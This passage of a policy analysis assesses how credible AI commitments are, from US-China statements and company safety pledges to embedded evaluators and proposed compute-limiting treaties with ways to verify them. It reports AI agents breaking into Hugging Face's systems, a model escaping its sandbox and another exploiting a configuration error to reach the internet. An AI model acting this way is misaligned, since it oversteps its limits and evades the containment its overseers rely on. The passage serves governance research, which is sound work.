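| Budapest: Russia | Yes | Weakly | No | Invaded in 2014 and 2022 |
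| 1991 initiatives: United States | Partly | No | Partly | Largely carried out |
| 1991 initiatives: Soviet Union and Russia | Barely | No | Partly | Probably carried out in large part |

The pattern gives the three tests some support but cannot validate them. These are six famous agreements out of hundreds, chosen as illustrations, and anyone rating them already knows how they turned out. The cases are also not independent, because the United States or Russia is a party to all of them. Only Ukraine's promise clearly passed all three tests, and one success is very little evidence. Low ratings do not reliably predict failure either, since the United States kept its promise on biological weapons and both sides largely kept their 1991 promises. A proper trial would need a large sample of agreements, rated by people who did not know the outcomes.

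## AI commitments that governments and companies have made

Neither the United States nor China has yet promised to limit how capable its AI becomes. They have promised to keep humans in charge of certain military decisions and to talk to each other. American companies have gone further and promised to let outsiders examine their work, but they have already revised some earlier promises.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

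In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this in their own accounts of the meeting, in nearly the same words.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had also promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. Suppose a military AI system classified radar signals as an attack and recommended a response, which the president had four minutes to approve. That would be consistent with the Lima statement but hard to reconcile with the 2022 promise.

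Outsiders could hardly check even the narrow promise in the Lima statement. Nuclear command systems are among a state's most secret systems, and satellite images cannot show whether their software waits for human approval. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The Western public learned of it only in 1993. The statement also sets no penalty for breaking the promise, and a government could reverse it by changing software and standing orders.

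The statement therefore fails all three tests, yet it is probably the most dependable promise about AI that the two governments have made. It is nearly self-enforcing, because few leaders want a machine that can start a nuclear war without them. But the Soviet Union built Perimeter because its leaders feared that a first strike would kill them before they could give an order, and a Chinese government with the same fear would have a reason to automate more.

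### Other military uses

The United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The February version included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the November version did not. Endorsing states agree to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding. Each government judges its own conduct against phrases such as "appropriate care", so it is hard to name an act that would clearly break the declaration.

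Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in several ways. In one version, humans would always be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing its own target. In another, no "major" military operation would start without human involvement, and that probably would not cover the drone's choice.

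China's account is vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but nobody outside the room has the exact words. The Lima statement was narrower but much better documented.

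States also have more reason to break this promise than the one on nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations, whatever they are. A human would then still be involved, but only to approve the recommendation.

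### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026".

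The difference over the date hardly matters, but the one over the name could if an American official argued that an accident with an ordinary AI system was not an "SI incident". For now, the administration uses the two terms interchangeably. A more serious gap is that neither quoted passage defines an incident.

The November exchange seems to have produced very little in writing. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said in a speech that the dialogue now existed and that the two countries "are establishing" the channel, which suggests it was not yet working. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After the summit, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little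 results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Neither government seems to have publicised any separate session of the dialogue in November, so the leaders' meeting may itself have been the promised exchange.

In an earlier attempt at such a dialogue, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first talks on AI, but they held no second round before Biden left office.

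The American and Chinese governments can each easily tell whether the other attends meetings and answers messages, but either could stop at once and lose little. China cancelled several military talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China may well treat a channel on AI the same way, which would make the channel least dependable during a crisis.

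### Why company promises matter to a rival state

Private companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build the most capable American AI models, so a Chinese official who fears a sudden American lead has good reason to follow what they promise about pace and testing. If the companies did slow down, power would shift more gradually, which, in Powell's account of the commitment problem, makes peace easier to keep. Foreign governments may also learn things from the companies' accident reports that Washington would not tell them.

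But a company's pledge does not bind its government, whereas GATT's rules on import quotas bound governments but not companies. The government can still buy from a more willing supplier, fund its own project or pressure the company. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court, and OpenAI soon announced a deal to supply the armed forces. China's official would learn from this that Anthropic kept its promise but that the promise did not restrain the Pentagon.

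The companies and the government also disagree about how fast AI should develop. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the advance of its most capable models. According to VOA, Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

Unlike great powers, companies answer to courts. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets the state seek up to $1 million for a violation. But reversal is easy, because a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Courts may also punish companies for the harm itself. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes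 the state's attorney general's claim that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". A foreign government can't count on such a case, because California decides whether to sue and whether to settle.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish a framework for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

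Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. In 2025, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had one, none of them Chinese. Some were late, including Elon Musk's company xAI, which had only a draft in February 2025 and finished it that August.

It is much harder to tell whether a company would stop at its threshold, because the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety information weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google denied this, and nothing further happened to it. The parliamentarians could make the accusation only because Google had signed a public text, but the text set no penalty and named nobody to settle disputes.

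The record on similar promises is uneven. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score sixteen companies on voluntary commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The average company earned only about half the available points. The scores reflect what companies disclosed, so a company that kept its commitments without disclosing it would also score badly.

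### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. The policy sorted models into risk levels, and Anthropic promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (May 2025) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections without fully defining the fourth level. It had described the capabilities that would put a model in the fourth level, but not the detailed warning signs it had promised to specify. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

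A new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a larger change. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

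That is a serious argument against one-sided restraint. But Anthropic also had strong competitors in 2023, so its original promise depended on a condition it had not stated. To go back on the promise, it only had to issue a new document. Anthropic published the change openly and gave reasons, and it seems to have faced no consequences beyond some criticism. This is discouraging for a rival state, because Anthropic withdrew the promise in response to fiercer competition, which is when a rival would most want it to hold.

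### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were actions more than promises, but they show how quickly a company can stop and restart training. In July, some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

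The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had used the time to strengthen its defences, and that it had tested them by having AI agents try to break out, then fixed the flaws they found.

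OpenAI seems to have disclosed the restart only on 23 October, in the statement that The Tribune and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) report. If so, anyone relying on the pause wrongly believed for three weeks that it was still in effect. Nobody outside the company had to agree that the safeguards were good enough, either. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

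The pauses are some evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay, presumably at some loss to itself, when its own systems alarm it. They provide little evidence about whether it would stop because a foreign government was alarmed. The company kept its computers and staff during the pauses, so it could restart as soon as it decided to.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

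The government could punish a signatory in other ways, such as withholding contracts, but the accord doesn't commit it to doing so, and Trump has been reluctant to restrain the industry. The accord protects other states even less, because they are not parties to it and would have no standing to complain if Trump and the companies agreed to abandon it.

The accord has had some visible effect. OpenAI said its outside assessments support its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced its own assessments. Before signing, however, both companies had promised to admit evaluators, so the accord may have added little except a second reason to keep that promise.

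### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Amodei made the more demanding promise on 12 September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* (passage quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and immediately committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same.

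Evaluators had previously seen much less. When reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had five passages that were left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Other evaluators often tested only the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument seems right.

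On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (in French) describe the terms. A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of OpenAI's assessors, as set out in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and press reports.

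| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team and time** | Six people; Amodei promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| **What they can see** | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests and records |
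| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them as colleagues | Substantive talks only with pre-approved staff, unless OpenAI is told first | Only pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones |
| **What they may publish** | Their findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | A report, subject to redactions, with nothing about internal-only models |

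Anthropic has largely done what Amodei promised, at least for one evaluator, but it gives its other partners less. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's pledge. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher complaining that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the programme plausibly meets the White House accord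 but falls short of Altman's pledge, and welcomes it as a voluntary step. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, so it is too soon to call the pledge broken.

Two of OpenAI's restrictions limit what outsiders can learn. Transluce may study an unreleased model but may not publish results about it, although some of the worst incidents involved models that OpenAI had not released. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on the report but is part of the organisation under review. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, so readers at least know that information is missing.

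The dispute over what evaluators can publish resembles the transparency–security trade-off in arms control, but the secrets are commercial rather than military. Sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that both companies were seeking strict control over publication in early October. The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. Anthropic's eventual terms separate METR's embedded team even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had also asked in September for time to fix problems before evaluators published them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, although it also delays the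 warning.

The companies also keep control over who the evaluators are. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Gyges argued in September, before Anthropic had announced its terms, that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had over it. The terms address part of this, since METR can now publish findings that Anthropic dislikes. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. No law obliges Anthropic to keep METR, so the arrangement lasts as long as the company prefers it to the bad publicity that removing METR would bring.

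Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. METR says it takes no money from the large AI companies, though it gets free access to their models. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly for the first phase of Accenture's work, but says a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay instead.

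Good access raises the chance of detecting a violation only if evaluators have time to use it, so even a fully independent team may miss things. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports that three researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack had a total of six days on site. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had much worse judgement than human researchers.

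The evaluators' published reports are worth reading for a rival state, because the evaluators have seen more than any foreign intelligence service is likely to. But Chinese officials may not trust an American nonprofit, and the evaluators are looking for unsafe models and poor safeguards, not secret work for the American military. Amodei wants the evaluators to verify a slowdown, but no company has yet committed to a specific one that they could check.

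### Where weak promises help

The incident channel could be useful even though it does badly on two of the three tests. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If such agents broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for an American attack. Neither government would want a confrontation over it, and Fearon thought talking could help in such situations.

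The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 served this purpose. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards a damaged US ship, the *Liberty*, were going to investigate and not to join the fighting. An AI channel might be slower, because a government can only pass on what it knows. According to its own report, OpenAI took until 20 July to find that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack of 11–13 July.

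Weak promises can also help people prepare stronger ones. METR and Anthropic are working out how outsiders can examine an AI company without spreading its secrets, which negotiators of a stricter agreement would need to know. Critics can also quote a public text. OpenAI had to defend its programme in November because Altman had promised more in September.

A government can use the channel and read the evaluators' reports at little risk. But it would be unwise for a government to delay its own defences because of any promise in the table, since none requires anyone to give up something that would take long to rebuild.

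| Commitment | Observable? | Costly to violate? | Hard to reverse? | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | No | No | No | No known violation; close to self-enforcing |
| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | Barely | No | No | More than fifty states have endorsed it, without China or Russia |
| US and China: dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Yes, to each other | Weakly | No | Leaders met in November; no sign yet that the channel works |
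| US and China: humans in military decisions (November 2026) | No | No | No | No agreed public text |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Partly | Weakly | No | Twelve companies had published safety policies by 2025, some of them late |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards (2023) | Partly | Weakly | No | Dropped in February 2026 |
| OpenAI: pause until safeguards improve (September 2026) | Barely | Weakly | No | Ended after 11 days, on OpenAI's own judgement |
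| White House accord (September 2026) | Partly | Weakly | No | Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to bring in outside evaluators |
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Mostly | Weakly | No | METR has had employee-like access since October |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Mostly | Weakly | No | Limited pilots, short of the promised access |

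## Proposed international agreements on AI

Researchers have worked out in some detail what a promise to limit AI capabilities would require. Most proposals limit *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be, but the machines that supply it are expensive, run hot and are hard to hide.

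### What outsiders could see

Training a model requires specialised chips, *algorithms* (the methods by which the model learns) and people who understand both. It produces a file of *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

Chips are easiest to detect when thousands of them sit in one place. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement, draws about 700 watts. Sixteen use about as much power as four electric kettles, while 100,000 need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can photograph the power lines to a site that large and detect its heat. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite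 difficult to find.

A state that wanted to cheat would spread its chips out. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that better methods of distributed training will let many data centres work as one. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, because very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors inside them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips already sold are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so any register of chips would be missing many from the start.

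Research on algorithms leaves almost no sign that outsiders can observe. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, and a few hundred of them may be critical. A determined intelligence agency could keep track of many of these people, but it would probably miss three researchers trying a new approach on ordinary computers. Model weights are no easier to track, since a trillion-weight model can fit on a portable drive.

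Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about checking compliance with AI agreements, while Daley is more confident. Both views could be right, because checking a promise about large data centres is very different from checking a promise about research.

### Ways of checking

Counting chips does not show how they are being used. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one (*inference*), and most proposals would allow inference to continue.

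One way to check for a banned training run is to have the data centre record every job its chips carry out, then have inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs to verify the records. If the recorded work accounts for nearly all the available chip time, too little is left for a banned run. This standard is demanding. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in their proposed agreement, takes about 280,000 chip-hours. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so the inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of them. With 100,000 chips, the share rises to more than 99.6 per cent.

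Slowing the connections between groups of chips may be a simpler solution. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips used for inference mostly receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and very slow ones to everything outside it. The group could still answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. This works only as long as training needs fast connections, which is why some proposals would restrict research into training without them.

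| Method | What it could show | Stated readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns chips, and where | Can begin with sales records | Misses smuggled chips |
| Inspections of data centres | How many chips are there | Ready now | The state must admit inspectors |
| Slow cables | That a group of chips cannot join a large training run | Small changes to existing equipment | Better distributed training could defeat it |
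| Repeating recorded jobs | What the chips computed | Needs a data centre both sides trust | The jobs may contain secrets |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Needs more secure chips | A stolen digital key lets a chip report a false location |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Ready now, with strong precedents | People must dare to talk |

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure monitoring built into chips and thought it might take another two to five years. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are hopeful about the long run. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, some using chips or devices attached to them and others relying on people,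 so that a cheat who got past one layer could still be caught by another. But they say that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have had no serious testing.

More devices will not entirely solve the problem of proving a negative. Patell and Guest, drawing on Baker and colleagues, explain that a rival needs to know both that the AI systems it has been told about comply and that no others exist. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also stress how hard such negative claims are to verify.

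Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers to be effective at exposing hidden projects. The Soviet biological weapons programme gives some reason for doubt, because it stayed largely hidden for years despite its huge staff. AI researchers would have a stronger motive to talk if they feared that their own project might kill everyone, but a government could choose people who did not share that fear.

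### Guarantees built into chips

Data centres hold military and commercial secrets, so inspecting them involves a transparency–security trade-off. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* are one proposed solution. A small secure processor beside each AI chip would record or restrict what the chip did, and an enclosure would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The owner could then prove that it had followed a rule without showing inspectors what it was working on.

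Each side would suspect the other of building a backdoor into the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that rivals could design the device together and make each other justify every choice. Alternatively, everything could pass through two processors, one from each side, which would shut the chip down if they disagreed. Each side could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be as strong as possible.

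Inspectors would also have to check that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie give the example of taking apart one finished device in every thousand. If 1,000 devices had been altered, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one, and if 5,000 had been altered, the chance would be over 99 per cent. But they note that one altered device may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model's weights, and inspectors would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. The method is therefore much better at preventing a large secret training run than at preventing theft.

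Estimates of when these devices could be ready vary. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Patell and Guest cite a later estimate of "several years".

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most complete proposal is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. They believe that *artificial superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. Their treaty would therefore halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models.

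| Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Large training runs | Banned above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or above 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of an existing model |
| Medium training runs | From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, only with approved methods and the written consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Small training runs | Free below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
| Chips | Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored site within 120 days |
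| Research | Limits or bans on better training methods, distributed training, alternatives to machine learning and better AI chips |
| Enforcement | Sanctions and visa bans, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice, during which the state gives up or disables its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment |

The treaty's limits are strict enough to ban any new model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. The treaty allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues therefore chose sixteen H100s as the largest cluster an owner could keep unmonitored.

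Compliance would mostly be observable at large data centres. Inspectors could be on site permanently, and the American and Chinese intelligence agencies would receive everything the treaty's technical staff learned. Smaller clusters would be harder to observe. The treaty gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, but under the timetable in its appendix, they would not have registered the smallest until the second year.

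The procedure for inspecting a suspected secret site has a more serious flaw. An inspection needs the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The rule is weaker than the one it is modeled on, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even under that stronger rule, no member has ever requested such an inspection.

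The research limits would be even harder to check. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. They concede that a few people working on a different kind of AI might escape notice. American courts might also object to the limits. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb.

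Violating the treaty could be very costly for a small country, but it is much less clear that it would be for the United States or China. The Executive Council can declare a violation only by consensus, so the accused could block the finding. A member with credible evidence could still act alone, and the treaty calls on the others not to treat a measured strike as a provocation. But a nuclear power seems very unlikely to accept the bombing of its data centres on those terms, and its rival would know this before deciding whether to attack.

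Scher and colleagues rely more on a potential violator's fear of what it would build. If leaders believe that superintelligence would kill them too, they gain nothing by cheating, and the treaty needs little enforcement. But leaders who think they could control it may see an enormous gain. The treaty would thus be more secure among governments that already feared superintelligence than against the government most likely to break it.

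### What its authors and critics say

Scher and colleagues say that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, that the numbers in their draft treaty are guesses, and that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They propose working towards it in stages, beginning with hotlines and information exchanges. The US–China dialogue agreed in September 2026 would fit the early stages, although nothing suggests that either government sees it that way.

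They also warn that the design could become obsolete. It monitors training closely and inference much less, because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. If models could do a large share of AI research themselves, inspectors would also have to know what those models were working on, which would be far more intrusive. Models have become much more capable since August 2025.

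The case for such a long halt is also disputed. Scher and colleagues discuss a rival plan from Greenblatt and Shlegeris, two AI safety researchers, in which AI systems would do safety research quickly under close supervision, even though people do not fully trust these systems. If that worked, a pause of about a year might be enough. Scher and colleagues think the plan might work but would be an irresponsible gamble. The disagreement matters for credibility because a one-year promise is much easier to rely on than a thirty-year one.

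*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) criticised pauses in general before the draft appeared. Two of her objections are that a pause makes a sudden jump in capability more likely once it ends, and that it would push research underground or into countries with looser rules. The draft partly answers the first by letting the Executive Council cap chip production and by restricting research, so that developers would have fewer unused chips and ideas when the halt ended. It answers the second with worldwide enforcement, which requires far more cooperation than states have managed on most other subjects.

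Other governments could fairly object to the privileges of the United States and China. An American or Chinese inspector could block a medium-sized training run in France or India, but neither France nor India would have a vote on the council.

A conditional treaty would demand less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes strict oversight of all development above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit models and could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. More governments might sign, since they would give up little until the auditors found an unacceptable risk. But Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of testing models is still at an early stage, so the auditors may not recognise a dangerous one. The pause would also be easier to reverse, because it would begin when the developer already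 had the dangerous model's weights.

### Why reversal is the weak test

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles when they gave them up. By contrast, a state that joined the draft agreement would keep its AI chips, and it could use the same machines for the banned activity as for the permitted one. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under three hours. At the same rate, it could finish a run a thousand times larger in about four months.

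The staff may be just as ready to resume training. Ritchie's study of how weapons complexes decay suggests that skills fade when people stop practising them, but that takes years. Engineers who spend a pause running existing models will keep much of their skill, as OpenAI's quick return to training after its pauses in 2026 suggests. A long halt with a real research ban would do more to disperse them. Governments might then worry about where the engineers went, as they did about Soviet weapons scientists.

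A departing state has to give up its chips before it leaves, which makes the withdrawal terms look tougher than those of any treaty assessed earlier. But a state that wanted to leave to race ahead would have no reason to comply. It could announce its withdrawal, expel the inspectors and start training immediately. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and cite North Korea.

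Deletion is even harder to guarantee. If a government promised to erase a dangerous model, inspectors could watch technicians wipe every disk in the building and still not know whether someone had taken a copy the week before. The draft tries to stop anyone from improving existing models much, rather than to recall them. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the weights of many were already public. Controlling chips still helps, because a hidden copy is of limited use to someone with few machines to run it on.

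The barrier would also shrink even if everybody complied with the compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by about two-thirds each year. If the research ban failed and this continued, in little more than four years a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which sixteen chips can complete in a week without anybody's permission, would match what 10<sup>24</sup> achieves today. A single invention can cut the requirement by more than a typical year's progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. The treaty's technical staff could lower the thresholds, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

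### Making the way back longer

Negotiators could make an agreement take longer to reverse if governments were willing to pay for it. Scher and colleagues mention most of the options below but leave the harsher ones out of their draft.

| Remedy | Effect on reversal | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Slow cables between groups of chips | The owner must rewire before a large training run | Fairly low, with less freedom in using the chips |
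| Kill switches, or licences that expire | Other states can shut down a violator's chips | Each state gives its rival, and perhaps a skilled hacker, power over its data centres |
| Chips in a third country | The host can seize or destroy them | New buildings and power supplies, and dependence on the host |
| Destroying the chips | A violator must make or buy new ones | About $31,000 for each H100 at 2025 prices, and the loss of the services it provided |
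| Closing the chip supply chain as well | Rebuilding might take a decade or more | Probably the highest, since some of the same processes also make chips for phones |

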